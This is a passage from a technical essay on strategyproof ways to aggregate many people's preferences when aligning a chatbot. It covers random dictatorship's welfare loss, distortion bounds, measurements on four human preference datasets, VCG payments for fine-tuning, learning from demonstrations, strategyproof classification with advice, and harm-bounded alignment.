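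Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that strategyproofness loses little welfare when preferences are concentrated and a lot when they are dispersed. The first claim follows from the bound, but the second doesn't, because the bound is only an upper limit on the loss. For example, two agents with vectors $(1,3)$ and $(10,30)$ agree about everything, so the lottery loses nothing. The bound still allows a loss of 10.1, because the second agent's preferences are ten times as strong, which puts the vectors far apart.

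We can calculate the loss exactly. On query $z$, the lottery gives the wrong answer, by the standard of the average preference, whenever it draws an agent who disagrees with that preference. Each such mistake costs $|\alpha_z\cdot\bar\theta_w|$. If $D_z$ is the total weight $\lambda$ of the agents who disagree, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\,|\alpha_z\cdot\bar\theta_w|\;D_z\,\big].$$

In the two-query example, B and C disagree with the average about drugs, so two thirds of the draws lose ⅓, an expected loss of $\tfrac29$. Only C disagrees about politics, so one third of the draws lose 1, an expected loss of $\tfrac13$. The mean over the two queries is $\tfrac5{18}$, or about 0.28. In the example where one agent has a preference of 100 and nine oppose it, 90% of the draws lose 9.1, an expected loss of 8.19. The loss is large when the average preference is strong but most people disagree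 with it, which requires a minority to feel much more strongly than the majority.

### When everyone's utilities have the same range

Researchers in voting theory have obtained guarantees for random dictatorship by limiting how much voters can differ in the strength of their preferences. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) assume that every voter values their favourite option at 1 and their least favourite at 0. Their benchmark is range voting, where voters score each option from 0 to 1 and the option with the highest total wins. Range voting maximises total welfare if everyone is honest, but voters can gain by exaggerating.

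If there are only two options, this assumption gives everyone the same strength of preference, and majority voting is both strategyproof and optimal. Random dictatorship also does fairly well. If a share $p$ of voters favours the more popular option, majority voting gives average utility $p$, and random dictatorship with equal weights gives $p^2+(1-p)^2$. At worst, when $p$ is about 71%, random dictatorship gives about 83% of the average utility of majority voting.

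This looks much better than the fraction $2p-1$ from the three-subject example, which would be 41% for the same split. The behaviour is the same, but the zero point has moved from what a coin flip would give to the worst outcome for each voter. This change also affects the comparison for the two agents in the construction for Proposition 3. The optimum gives each of them 0.505 and the lottery gives 0.5 on average, so on this scale the lottery attains 99% of the optimum instead of none of it. Readers therefore need to know the zero point to interpret a distortion of 3, or an unbounded one.

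With more than two options, the guarantee weakens quickly even on this more favourable scale. With $m$ options and many voters, random dictatorship with equal weights guarantees only about $1/m$ of the best possible welfare, which is the same order of magnitude as picking an option at random. The bad case is again a shared second choice that nobody ranks first.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve on this with another strategyproof rule. With probability 3/4 it picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws a voter and picks at random from that voter's top $\sqrt m$ options. They prove that it always attains at least $0.37\,m^{-3/4}$ of the optimum, by dividing the possibilities into three cases:

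- If even the best option has little support, a random option is close enough to it.
- If voters like many options, a random option is good on average.
- In the remaining case, a fair number of voters must have the best option among their top $\sqrt m$, so the second part of the rule picks it often enough.

*Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) raises the guarantee to the order of $m^{-2/3}$. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen had proved that strategyproof rules that use only rankings, or that draw one voter and use only that voter's ballot, can't guarantee more than $5m^{-2/3}$, so no such rule can improve on this order.

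The proof of the ceiling is easiest to follow with 1,000 options. Of 1,099 voters, 100 value one particular option at nearly 1, but each ranks ten others just above it. The other 999 voters all have different favourites and consider that option worthless. Its total value is still about 100, while every other option totals about 2. Under a strategyproof rule that treats options alike, a ballot can't add more to an option's chance of being picked than to the chance of any option ranked above it on that ballot. So even if the rule draws a ballot from one of the option's 100 supporters, it picks the option at most one time in eleven, and overall it does so less than 1% of the time.

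For 1,000 options, random dictatorship guarantees about 0.1% of the optimum, the rule that uses the top $\sqrt m$ options guarantees 0.2%, and no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 5%. The improved rules also give up unanimity, and a developer is unlikely to want a chatbot that ignores everyone's preferences three times out of four, even when they all agree.

With three options the trade-off is less extreme. Random dictatorship guarantees about half of the optimal welfare. Another rule also draws a voter, but picks their favourite 49% of the time and otherwise picks at random from their top two. It guarantees 61%, but if everyone has the same favourite, it picks that option only 74% of the time. A rule that also uses how highly the voter rates their second choice can guarantee more than 66%, which no strategyproof rule based on rankings alone can match.

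Less is known about strategyproof rules that make full use of ratings. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that none can guarantee 94% of the highest total rating, and the best known rules guarantee much less. In their example, three voters rate a compromise option at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. It has the highest total, so a nearly optimal rule must pick it more than half of the time. But the first voter prefers another option, and can give that one the highest reported total by rating the compromise near zero.

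### When preferences are distances

Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, get a much stronger guarantee by assuming instead that voters and options are points in a space, and that an option is worse for a voter the farther away it is. The distances obey the triangle inequality, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. Distortion here is the expected total distance from the voters to the mechanism's chosen option, divided by the lowest total distance any option achieves, so the best possible value is 1. With $n$ voters, the distortion of equal-weight random dictatorship is at most $3-\tfrac2n$, however many options there are.

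The triangle inequality is enough to derive this. Let $X$ be the best option, and suppose the draw picks voter $j$, whose favourite is $Y$. Voter $j$ is at least as close to $Y$ as to $X$, so the distance from $X$ to $Y$, going by way of $j$, is at most $2d(j,X)$. Any other voter $i$ can reach $Y$ by way of $X$, so

$$d(i,Y)\;\le\;d(i,X)+2\,d(j,X).$$

When we sum over all voters and average over the draw, the first term contributes the optimal cost once and the second contributes it twice, which gives a factor of 3. The saving of $\tfrac2n$ comes from voter $j$, whose own cost is at most $d(j,X)$ instead of $3d(j,X)$.

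The bound is tight. Suppose options $X$ and $W$ are one unit apart, nine voters are located at $X$, and a tenth is halfway between the two and barely prefers $W$. The voters' total distance from the chosen option is 0.5 if it is $X$ and 9.5 if it is $W$. The lottery picks $W$ a tenth of the time, so the expected total distance is 1.4, or 2.8 times the optimum.

If every voter's ideal is one of the options, the bound falls to $2-\tfrac2n$, because the drawn voter then gets exactly their ideal. A chatbot that can produce almost any answer may be closer to this case than an election with a few candidates is.

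No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3 from rankings alone. *On Voting and Facility Location* extends this limit to every deterministic strategyproof rule, even if people report their exact positions on a line. Random dictatorship's distortion is always slightly below 3, although with 2,387 voters the difference is less than 0.001. Like random dictatorship, plurality voting uses only people's first choices, but Anshelevich and Postl note that its distortion can be very large.

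Randomized rules that need not be strategyproof might do better. Researchers long conjectured that one of them would achieve a distortion of 2, until Pulyassary and Swamy (2021), in *On the Randomized Metric Distortion Conjecture*, found a case in which every rule has a distortion of at least 2.063. Research on the exact limit continues, for example in Frank (2026), *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*.

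A bound of 3 is compatible with the argument that no strategyproof rule can guarantee anything, as the agent with a preference of 100 shows. If that agent is at the first answer, the two answers are 100 apart. The triangle inequality then requires the nine who prefer the second answer by 1 to be at least 49.5 from it and 50.5 from the first. At those minimum distances, the average distance is 45.45 to the first answer and 54.55 to the second. The lottery picks the first a tenth of the time, so its expected average distance is 53.64, only 1.18 times the optimum.

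The lottery still loses 8.19 per person, but the ratio is now small because the nine agents have a large cost whichever answer the chatbot gives. The metric assumption is reasonable when people who are nearly indifferent between two very different options are unhappy with both. But people can also be nearly indifferent because the question hardly affects them. The nine agents may never ask about drugs, and then the developer can't tell from the bound of 3 how much the tenth loses from the lottery.

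## Losses measured on four sets of human preferences

The worst cases in the previous section used preferences constructed to make random dictatorship perform badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured its welfare loss on real people's preferences, using four sets of choices that other researchers had collected. The equal-weight lottery lost between 16% and 42% of the utilitarian optimum.

### The people and their choices

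The kidney data have the five features from Boerstler and colleagues' second study: years of life gained, years on the waiting list, elderly dependants, weekly working hours after the transplant, and obesity. The food data come from 412 Food Rescue, a programme that distributes donated food. Nineteen people with different roles in the programme each made 45 choices between possible recipients, described by seven features including distance, income and poverty. The self-driving car data come from the Moral Machine and have one feature for each of 20 types of character, such as old men, doctors and dogs.

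Chatbot answers don't come with a list of features, so for the 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment data, the features had to come from the text. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the method. A language model gives reasons to choose each answer in a pair, condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions, and judges which of two answers scores higher on each dimension. A regression then finds the direction in a text encoder's 4,096-dimensional output that best predicts those scores.

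The Community Alignment analysis uses 15 such dimensions. When Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas tried the method on chatbot answers, 15 dimensions captured only about 6% of the variance in the encoder's output, while the best possible 15 would have captured about seven times as much. The features may still capture what people care about, because much of that variance may be irrelevant to anyone's choice. But nobody has shown that 15 are enough, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that they are.

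### From choices to welfare

Each person gets a separate fit. If $\alpha_t$ is the feature difference in comparison $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 when the person picked the first option and −1 when they picked the second, the fitted preference vector minimises

$$\sum_t \log\big(1+e^{-y_t\,\alpha_t\cdot\theta}\big)+\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2.$$

The sum rewards vectors that make the person's choices probable under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, and the last term penalises long vectors.

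The penalty can make the benchmark give more weight to people who answered more questions. Suppose two people always pick the option with more of some feature, and the options always differ by one unit. If one answers 20 questions and the other 200, their fitted weights are 2.1 and 3.9. The utilitarian optimum then counts the second person almost twice as much, although both were perfectly consistent. Random dictatorship does not depend on the length of each person's weight vector, so it treats them equally.

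Wojtowicz and colleagues compute the feasible set by assuming that the model will face the same queries as the participants did. These queries determine the zonotope. Even with thousands of queries, the utilitarian optimum and each person's ideal impact are easy to find, because both can be computed one query at a time.

### The losses

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the loss in each data set with the *average majority margin*,

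$$M=\mathbb{E}_z\Big|\tfrac1N\sum_n s_{z,n}\Big|,$$

where $s_{z,n}$ is person $n$'s vote on query $z$, either 1 or −1. The margin is 1 if everyone agrees on every query and 0 if every query splits the population evenly. An 80 to 20 split on every query gives 0.6.

| Choices about | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
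| Recipients of donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Self-driving cars | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses are shares of the optimum's gain over a coin flip, so in the kidney data the lottery keeps 84.3% of that gain.

The loss falls as the margin rises, and much of this is arithmetic. The previous section showed that the lottery loses $\mathbb{E}_z[|\alpha_z\cdot\bar\theta_w|\,D_z]$, where $D_z$ is the share of people who disagree with the average preference on query $z$. The optimum is worth half of $\mathbb{E}_z|\alpha_z\cdot\bar\theta_w|$. The relative loss is therefore

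$$\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[|\alpha_z\cdot\bar\theta_w|\,D_z\big]}{\mathbb{E}_z|\alpha_z\cdot\bar\theta_w|},$$

which is twice the average share of people who disagree, with more weight on queries where the average preference is strong. If that preference were equally strong on every query and the majority always shared it, the loss would be exactly $1-M$. That would be 34%, 40%, 48% and 59%, going down the table.

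The measured losses are all well below these values. In the kidney data, for example, the minority on a typical query is 17% of the participants, but about 8% disagree with the average preference when queries are weighted by the strength of that preference. People disagree less where more is at stake, at least as measured by the fits, so random dictatorship does better than the margin alone would suggest.

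A high margin does not guarantee a small loss. In the earlier example, where one agent's preference of 100 opposed nine preferences of 1, the margin is 0.8 and the lottery loses 180% of the optimum. Four data sets are also too few to establish how margin and loss are related in general. If they were unrelated, the losses would still fall in this order one time in 24.

Wojtowicz and colleagues say the losses are limited because the structure behind their worst case doesn't arise in these data. They add that people in the kidney and food data mostly agree about the direction of each preference and differ in its strength, while people in the other two data sets also disagree about direction. But the lottery loses more in the food data than on chatbot answers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

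People can prefer the same features and still disagree on a query. Suppose everyone prefers recipients who are poor and close by, but one person gives these features weights $(3,1)$ and another gives them $(1,3)$. If one recipient is a unit poorer and the other a unit closer, the first person votes for the poorer recipient and the second for the closer one. Choices between recipients often involve such trade-offs, and the margin of 0.52 shows that the 19 participants disagreed about many of them.

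The comparison also leaves out majority voting on each query, which is strategyproof too and needs no information beyond the votes. In the three-subject examples, majority voting reached the optimum in one case and did worse than the lottery in the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues could have calculated its loss from the same fitted vectors. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the measured loss comes from requiring strategyproofness and how much from choosing random dictatorship.

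### Who ends up below a coin flip

An average loss can hide large differences between people. Wojtowicz and colleagues examine these differences by multiplying everyone's fitted vector by a precision parameter $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ makes choices more consistent, and at $\beta=100$ they are close to deterministic. At that setting, some Community Alignment annotators have negative welfare under random dictatorship, meaning they would be better off with a chatbot that answered by coin flip. Some also do under the utilitarian optimum and under pooled RLHF. A later section covers a rule that guarantees everyone a minimum level of welfare.

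At high precision, welfare varies least across people under random dictatorship in all four data sets, partly because the lottery compromises on disputed queries and so has a smaller impact. With A, B and C, welfare ranges from −1 to 1.5 at the utilitarian optimum and from −1/6 to 1/3 under the equal-weight lottery, but the mean also falls from 1/3 to 1/18. Welfare would not vary across people if a chatbot flipped a coin for every answer. Low variation is therefore a weak argument for the lottery unless the worst-off people also do better, as C does in this example.

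Pooled RLHF comes a distant second on this measure, which is puzzling. At high precision the labels should contain almost no noise, so pooled RLHF with equal labelling shares should match the lottery. The two can differ if the shares vary between queries. They would also differ if the analysis fitted the pooled parameter to the original labels and then scaled it up, since that would make the model nearly deterministic. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't explain the gap.

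### Testing the linear fit

All these figures assume linear utilities. To test the assumption, Wojtowicz and colleagues added the square of every feature, so that the probability of choosing option A over option B became

$$\sigma\big(\theta\cdot(\phi_A-\phi_B)+\gamma\cdot(\phi_A^2-\phi_B^2)\big).$$

For example, this lets an extra year of life matter less to someone who already stands to gain twenty. Each person's choices were split into five parts, and both models predicted each part after being fitted to the other four.

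Log loss, reported alongside accuracy, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.693.

| Choices about | Log loss, linear | Log loss, quadratic | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, quadratic | People the squares helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 0.285 | 0.263 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 56 of 77 |
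| Recipients of donated food | 0.447 | 0.542 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 3 of 19 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.512 | 0.544 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 1,079 of 2,387 |
| Self-driving cars | 1.005 | 2.024 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1 of 200 |

For the self-driving car data they also tried adding the products of all pairs of features, which didn't help either.

Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that the linear model is the better estimator in three of the four data sets. This is a fair reason to use it, but weak evidence that people's utilities are linear. With 45 to 69 choices per person, a more flexible model can do worse even if it is closer to the truth, because it has more weights to estimate. Only the kidney data, with 480 choices per person, give the quadratic model a good chance, and it predicts better there. It predicts 92.5% of choices on repeated questions, where no model could exceed 93.1% because people sometimes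 answer the same question differently.

The error may still be harmless. Wojtowicz and colleagues treated the quadratic utilities as true and calculated the *welfare regret*, the share of welfare lost when a utilitarian model uses the linear fits to decide. It was 0.9% for food, 1.1% for kidneys, 1.7% for self-driving cars and 4.0% for chatbot answers. The regret is small because the two fits lead to different decisions only when they differ on which option is better on average, and in those cases the options tend to be nearly equal in value.

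The kidney figure is the most informative, since in the other data sets the benchmark model predicts people no better overall, or clearly worse. But welfare regret concerns the utilitarian optimum, and a small value doesn't show that random dictatorship would lose the same amount under quadratic utilities. The lottery depends on each person's votes, which can change even when the average preference doesn't.

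### Noise that looks like disagreement

The self-driving car data give the highest loss and the least reliable fits. The fitted model's log loss of 1.005 is worse than a coin flip's because the model often assigns high probability to the wrong choice. Its accuracy is 60%, modestly better than chance.

Such errors probably inflate the measured loss. If they are independent across people, they mostly cancel in the average vector but remain in each person's votes. Suppose people truly split 90 to 10 on a query, and the fit gets a fifth of the votes wrong at random. The fitted split is then 74 to 26, and the lottery's apparent loss on that query rises from 20% to 52%. A developer who could learn people's true preferences would lose less than the table shows, but one who had to rely on the same fits would incur the larger loss, because the model would follow the wrong votes.

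Wojtowicz and colleagues checked for noise in a related measure, how much including one person's data affects another person's welfare. They estimated these effects twice, from random halves of everyone's choices. The two estimates correlated at 0.90 in the kidney data, 0.46 for food, 0.39 for chatbot answers and 0.08 for self-driving cars. Some of the difference in loss between the data sets may therefore reflect how well the fits capture each person's preferences.

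Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a bound on the expected shortfall from using a random sample's optimum for the whole population. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of participants, so for equally varied preferences it is about eleven times as large for 19 people as for 2,387. They also resampled participants to see how stable the lottery's welfare was, but the reported losses have no error margins. The five-point gap between food and chatbot answers could easily be due to chance.

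The choice of queries also affects every figure. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* deliberately generated varied candidate answers, because ordinary sampling produced answers too similar to reveal people's preferences. The choices a deployed chatbot faces may therefore divide its users less, or differently. In the kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues drew most patients' features at random, and random pairs of patients are unlikely to match the decisions a hospital faces. The six pairs they repeated in every session probably make little difference, since the average margin in participants' answers to those pairs is about 0.62, close to the overall 0.66.

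Nobody seems to have replicated the loss estimates independently yet. The code is public, though the food data are not.

### No test of misreporting

The experiments measure how much welfare random dictatorship loses when everybody is honest, but not the losses from manipulation that it prevents. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to choices that people had already made for other studies, so no participant could gain by misleading the mechanisms. The utilitarian optimum in the table is therefore the welfare a developer would get if everybody reported their preferences honestly.

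A developer also needs to know how far welfare would fall under a utilitarian rule once people started to exaggerate. In the kidney case, random dictatorship loses 15.7% of welfare, so it would be worse than a utilitarian rule that lost 10% to exaggeration but better than one that lost half. In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting was not yet a major issue for chatbots, but would probably become one as AI systems made more consequential decisions. To measure the drop in welfare, an experiment would have to let participants' answers determine an outcome they care about, and compare what they report under each rule.

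## Other ways to get truthful reports, and what they cost

No strategyproof rule can respond to how strongly one person feels compared with another, but this result depends on assumptions that a developer may be able to change. It assumes that agents pay nothing for their influence and lose nothing by lying, that the developer has no information except the reports, and that reporting honestly must be each agent's best option in every case.

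### Charging agents for their influence

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool of auction theory, keeps the utilitarian rule and adds a bill. The developer finds the impact $\psi^\star$ with the highest total welfare according to the reports $r_m$, and charges each agent for the welfare the others lose because that agent took part:

$$p_n=\max_{\psi}\sum_{m\neq n}r_m\cdot\psi\;-\;\sum_{m\neq n}r_m\cdot\psi^\star.$$

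The first term is the best total the others could have had without agent $n$, and agent $n$'s report can't change it. After paying, the agent is left with $\theta_n\cdot\psi^\star+\sum_{m\neq n}r_m\cdot\psi^\star$ minus that fixed amount. So the agent wants the developer to maximise the agent's own true welfare plus everyone else's reported welfare, which the developer does if the agent reports honestly.

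In the two-query example, the optimum is a chatbot that is frank about drugs and politics. If preferences are measured in money, the bills are as follows:

| Agent | Welfare from the chatbot | Payment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Without A, the best chatbot for B and C together would be guarded about drugs and give them a total welfare of 0.5. With A, their total is −0.5, so A pays the difference of 1. B and C pay nothing because neither lowers the total of the other two. If C reports $(-10,-10)$, the lie that worked before, the chatbot again becomes guarded about everything and C's welfare rises to 1. But the total for A and B falls from 2 to −2, so C pays 4 and ends up with −3.

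Wojtowicz and colleagues compare their measure of how one person's data affects other people's welfare to the VCG payment, but they don't propose to charge for it.

### Payments for fine-tuning a language model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt VCG to a platform that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. Group $i$ has $w_i$ members who share a reward model, and $v_i(\theta)$ is the average reward that a model with parameters $\theta$ earns by that standard. The platform doesn't know the groups' sizes or their reward models. It trains the model to maximise

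$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(\theta)-D_f(\theta\,\|\,\theta_{\text{init}}),$$

where $D_f$ penalises the model for moving away from its starting point $\theta_{\text{init}}$.

Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating its dislike of its least favourite answer, because training then moves probability towards answers the group prefers. Sun and colleagues prove that this lie works whenever a group gives every answer a positive reward and does not value them all equally. A second, more technical theorem covers most cases in which the lowest reward is already zero.

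Their payment rule is the VCG formula with the penalty included in the others' total. It makes honestly reporting both its reward model and its size the best choice for each group. They also prove that, for common penalties such as the KL divergence, a group's payment under any other truthful rule can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. A platform that trains this way and wants honest reports therefore has little choice about its prices.

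Honest groups never end up with negative utility as long as rewards are never negative. More generally, VCG leaves an honest agent at least as well off as a model trained without their report would. For C, that minimum is the −1 in the table.

The payments tolerate some error in the reward models. If no reward is off by more than $\varepsilon$, group $i$ can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its preferences. For a group of seven with rewards between 0 and 1, errors of up to 0.05 allow a gain of at most 0.7, compared with the 7 that the best possible model would be worth to the group.

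Calculating the bills for $n$ groups takes $n$ extra training runs, because the platform needs to know what it would have trained without each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Comparing the final model with checkpoints saved during the main run requires no extra training, but loses the strict guarantee of truthfulness. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but may produce negative payments. In the linear model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the developer could avoid the extra training by adding up the preference vectors of everyone except the agent being billed and settling each query by the sign of the total.

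Sun and colleagues also ran simulations with Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023. In one, a group that wanted harmless answers shared the model with a group that wanted humorous ones. When the first group overstated its size or exaggerated its difference from the other group, it got a model it valued more, but its bill rose by more than the gain. Simple lies would therefore work without payments. Because the groups were reward models, the simulations don't show whether people would understand the bill well enough to be honest. The platform also chose from a finite set of blended models instead of training a new one for every report.

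### Who can pay, and who gets the money

Payments measure how strongly people feel by how much they are willing to pay. In the earlier example, one agent prefers the first of two answers by 100 and nine agents each prefer the second by 1. The lone agent can get the first answer by paying 9. But if that agent has only 5 to spend, the chatbot gives the second answer, even though it has by far the most at stake. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, make the same objection to voting schemes in which people pay for influence, because utility is hard to infer from willingness to pay when voters have unequal wealth.

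Under VCG, A, B and C get a total welfare of 1 from the optimal chatbot, but A pays 1 for it. If the developer keeps the payment, the three are left with a total of 0, while the equal-weight lottery gives them 1/6 and charges nothing. VCG is therefore better than the lottery here only if the payment benefits someone whose welfare counts.

Returning the money can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose the developer splits A's payment equally among the three agents. If B reports $(-1.9,\,3)$ instead of $(-1,\,3)$, the chatbot stays the same, but A's bill rises to 1.45 and B's refund rises from 0.33 to 0.48. A refund avoids this problem only if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. A developer who keeps the money has a similar incentive to lie, since inventing a fourth agent with preferences $(-0.9,\,0)$ would raise A's bill by the same amount.

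False accounts are a problem for VCG as well. If A registers twice and reports $(3,3)$ both times, removing either account still leaves the chatbot frank about everything. Neither account changes the result on its own, so A pays nothing. Under the scheme of Sun and colleagues, a group can't gain by overstating its size, but this holds only when the group reports as a single unit.

### Evidence from people's own work

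People may also be honest because a lie would spoil something else they care about. In a multi-principal assistance game, several people each have a private reward function and first do a task themselves. A robot watches, infers what they want, and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. If $\tau_i$ is the way person $i$ does the task and $g$ is the robot's rule, person $i$ chooses $\tau_i$ to maximise

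$$\beta R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i}))\big].$$

The weight $\beta$ measures how much people care about the results of their own work relative to the robot's.

When $\beta$ is zero, the work is only a message to the robot, and Gibbard's theorem for rules that use chance applies. Fickinger and colleagues show how to manipulate a common type of algorithm that makes the robot match the average of what people demonstrate. Someone who wants the robot to do four units of work, and sees another person do two, can do six to bring the average to four. The researchers computed the best lie quickly in a small simulated world, so people can't count on manipulation being too hard to work out.

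When $\beta$ is large enough, no gain from the robot can make up for doing one's own work badly. Fickinger and colleagues assume that rewards are whole numbers between 0 and $M$, and state that if $\beta>M$, every person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, under any robot rule. This is because a person who performs worse loses at least one unit of reward, which counts $\beta$ times. However, $M$ is their limit on the reward from a single step. Over $T$ steps the robot's work can be worth up to $TM$, so longer tasks appear to need $\beta>TM$.

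If rewards need not be whole numbers, the condition becomes $\beta>M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one. Someone who is nearly indifferent loses almost no reward by misleading the robot, so a small gap requires a very large $\beta$. With $M=10$, a gap of 0.5 requires $\beta$ to exceed 20, and a gap of 0.01 requires it to exceed 1,000.

Below the threshold, some people still have a reason to lie, but fewer than if the work had no consequences. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters who choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random and each voter's utilities adding up to 1. A voter has a reason to vote strategically under a third of all possible utility functions when $\beta=0$, and under a ninth when $\beta=1$.

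Suppose a voter has utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three options, and the other two voters have picked the second and third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 to the voter, while a vote for the second option makes it win, which is worth 0.4. If the voter also receives the utility of the option they vote for, weighted by $\beta=1$, lying gains 0.07 from the outcome but loses 0.1 from the vote itself, so honesty is better. With utilities of 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12, lying gains 0.10 and loses only 0.02, so the voter does better by lying.

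Even when people work honestly, we learn only which option each person likes best. Fickinger and colleagues note that if two people have utilities $(0.6,\,0.4,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.4,\,0.6)$, the second option has the highest total utility, but neither person will demonstrate it. Random dictatorship never picks this shared second choice either.

Their second design gets more information by letting people act repeatedly. Each person takes an action in every round but gets its reward only the first time they choose it. Since people prefer rewards sooner, they take their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on. The robot gives an action one point when someone takes it in the first round, half a point in the second and a third of a point in the third. Half of the time it picks its own action with probability proportional to the points, and otherwise it picks one at random. The points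 work like the tickets in Zeckhauser's variation on random dictatorship, so a shared second choice has a better chance of being picked. If $M$ now stands for the number of actions, the best total welfare is at most of the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$ times what the robot attains. The guarantee requires people's rewards to be on a common scale, because the order in which people act doesn't show how strongly they feel.

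Annotators paid per comparison have a $\beta$ near zero, since they never use the answers they pick. A user who chooses between two drafts of a letter and then has to send one can give more honest evidence, provided the choice also reflects what they want the model to do for others. Such data may be hard to collect on the questions that divide people most.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to post racist messages in 2016, would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts. But fear of an employer discourages unpopular statements whether or not they are sincere, so someone who really wanted frank answers about drugs might hide that preference.

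### Learning from labels that people have a stake in

Companies already train models on data from people who care about the result. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) describes shop managers at retailers such as Zara, who report expected demand to a central warehouse and want plenty of stock for their own shops. It cites evidence that managers have distorted these figures when a popular item was scarce.

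Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012), in *Algorithms for strategyproof classification*, study the version with yes-or-no labels. Agents disagree about how to label a set of examples, and a mechanism picks one classifier from a fixed family. Each agent wants the classifier to match their own labels as often as possible. If all agents label the same examples, variants of random dictatorship are truthful and keep the expected number of errors, summed over agents, within three times the minimum. For truthful mechanisms that don't use chance, the best possible ratio of errors to the minimum grows in proportion to the number of agents. If the family has only two classifiers, the ratios are 2 with chance and 3 without. These guarantees are the best that any truthful mechanism can offer.

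The result by Anshelevich and Postl has the same factor of 3. Their proof applies here unchanged, because the number of examples on which two labellings differ is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

The example of the three agents with preference vectors $(1,1,-1)$, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(-1,1,1)$ shows that this measure is incomplete. A chatbot that is frank about all three subjects makes three errors, one against each agent's preferences. A chatbot that follows any single agent makes four. The lottery therefore makes only a third more errors than the optimum, but it attains only a third of the optimum's gain over a coin flip.

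In that example, taking a majority vote on each query makes the fewest errors and is truthful. This can't always be done in classification, because the majority's labels may not fit any classifier in the family. *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* uses a theorem from social choice to show that, with shared examples, a truthful mechanism must pick a dictator at random with fixed probabilities. When agents label different examples, *On the limits of dictatorial classification* proves that truthful mechanisms can't guarantee any constant ratio for some common families, including classifiers that separate examples with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

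Balkanski and Zhu ask whether a developer can do better with *advice*, a guess at the best answer based on something other than the reports, such as last year's sales. The advice may be wrong, so they measure a mechanism's error relative to the minimum both when the advice is correct and when it is as bad as possible.

The first problem is to choose one number that fits everyone's figures. A standard truthful rule takes the median of each manager's figures, then the median of those medians. In the worst case, its error is three times the smallest possible. For example, suppose just over half of the managers have slightly more 1s than 0s in their data, and the rest have only 0s. About three quarters of all the figures are then 0, but the rule picks 1 because most of the managers' medians are 1.

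The version with advice adds extra votes for the advised number before taking the final median. A setting $\gamma$ between 0 and 2 controls how many votes are added. The error is at most $1+\gamma$ times the minimum if the advice is right and $1+4/\gamma$ times if it is wrong. With $\gamma=0.5$, the developer adds 60 votes for every 100 figures. Correct advice of 0 then easily outweighs the misleading medians, and the error is at most 1.5 times the minimum. But if the advice is wrong, overruling it takes about 80% of the managers' votes, and the error can be nine times the minimum. Balkanski and Zhu prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism can achieve a better trade-off.

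Advice is much less useful for choosing among three or more labellings. If a randomized mechanism for $n$ agents improves on random dictatorship's ratio of $3-\tfrac2n$ when the advice is right, its ratio can grow with $n$ when the advice is wrong. A developer with a good estimate of what people want can therefore safely use it as advice to set a single strictness level, but not to choose among many combinations of answers.

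### Guaranteeing everyone a minimum

The remaining option is to give up strategyproofness and protect people from bad outcomes directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose *harm-bounded alignment*, which maximises weighted utilitarian welfare subject to a floor $b_n$ for every agent:

$$\max_{\psi}\ \bar\theta_w\cdot\psi\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta_n\cdot\psi\ge b_n\ \text{ for every } n.$$

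Each floor removes the part of the zonotope where an agent's welfare is below that floor. Theorem 4 covers any set of linear constraints that the developer can satisfy together. Corollary 2 applies it to floors and states that the solution also maximises ordinary weighted welfare if agent $n$'s weight rises from $w_n$ to $w_n+\eta_n$. The extra weight $\eta_n$ is zero unless the agent's welfare is exactly at the floor.

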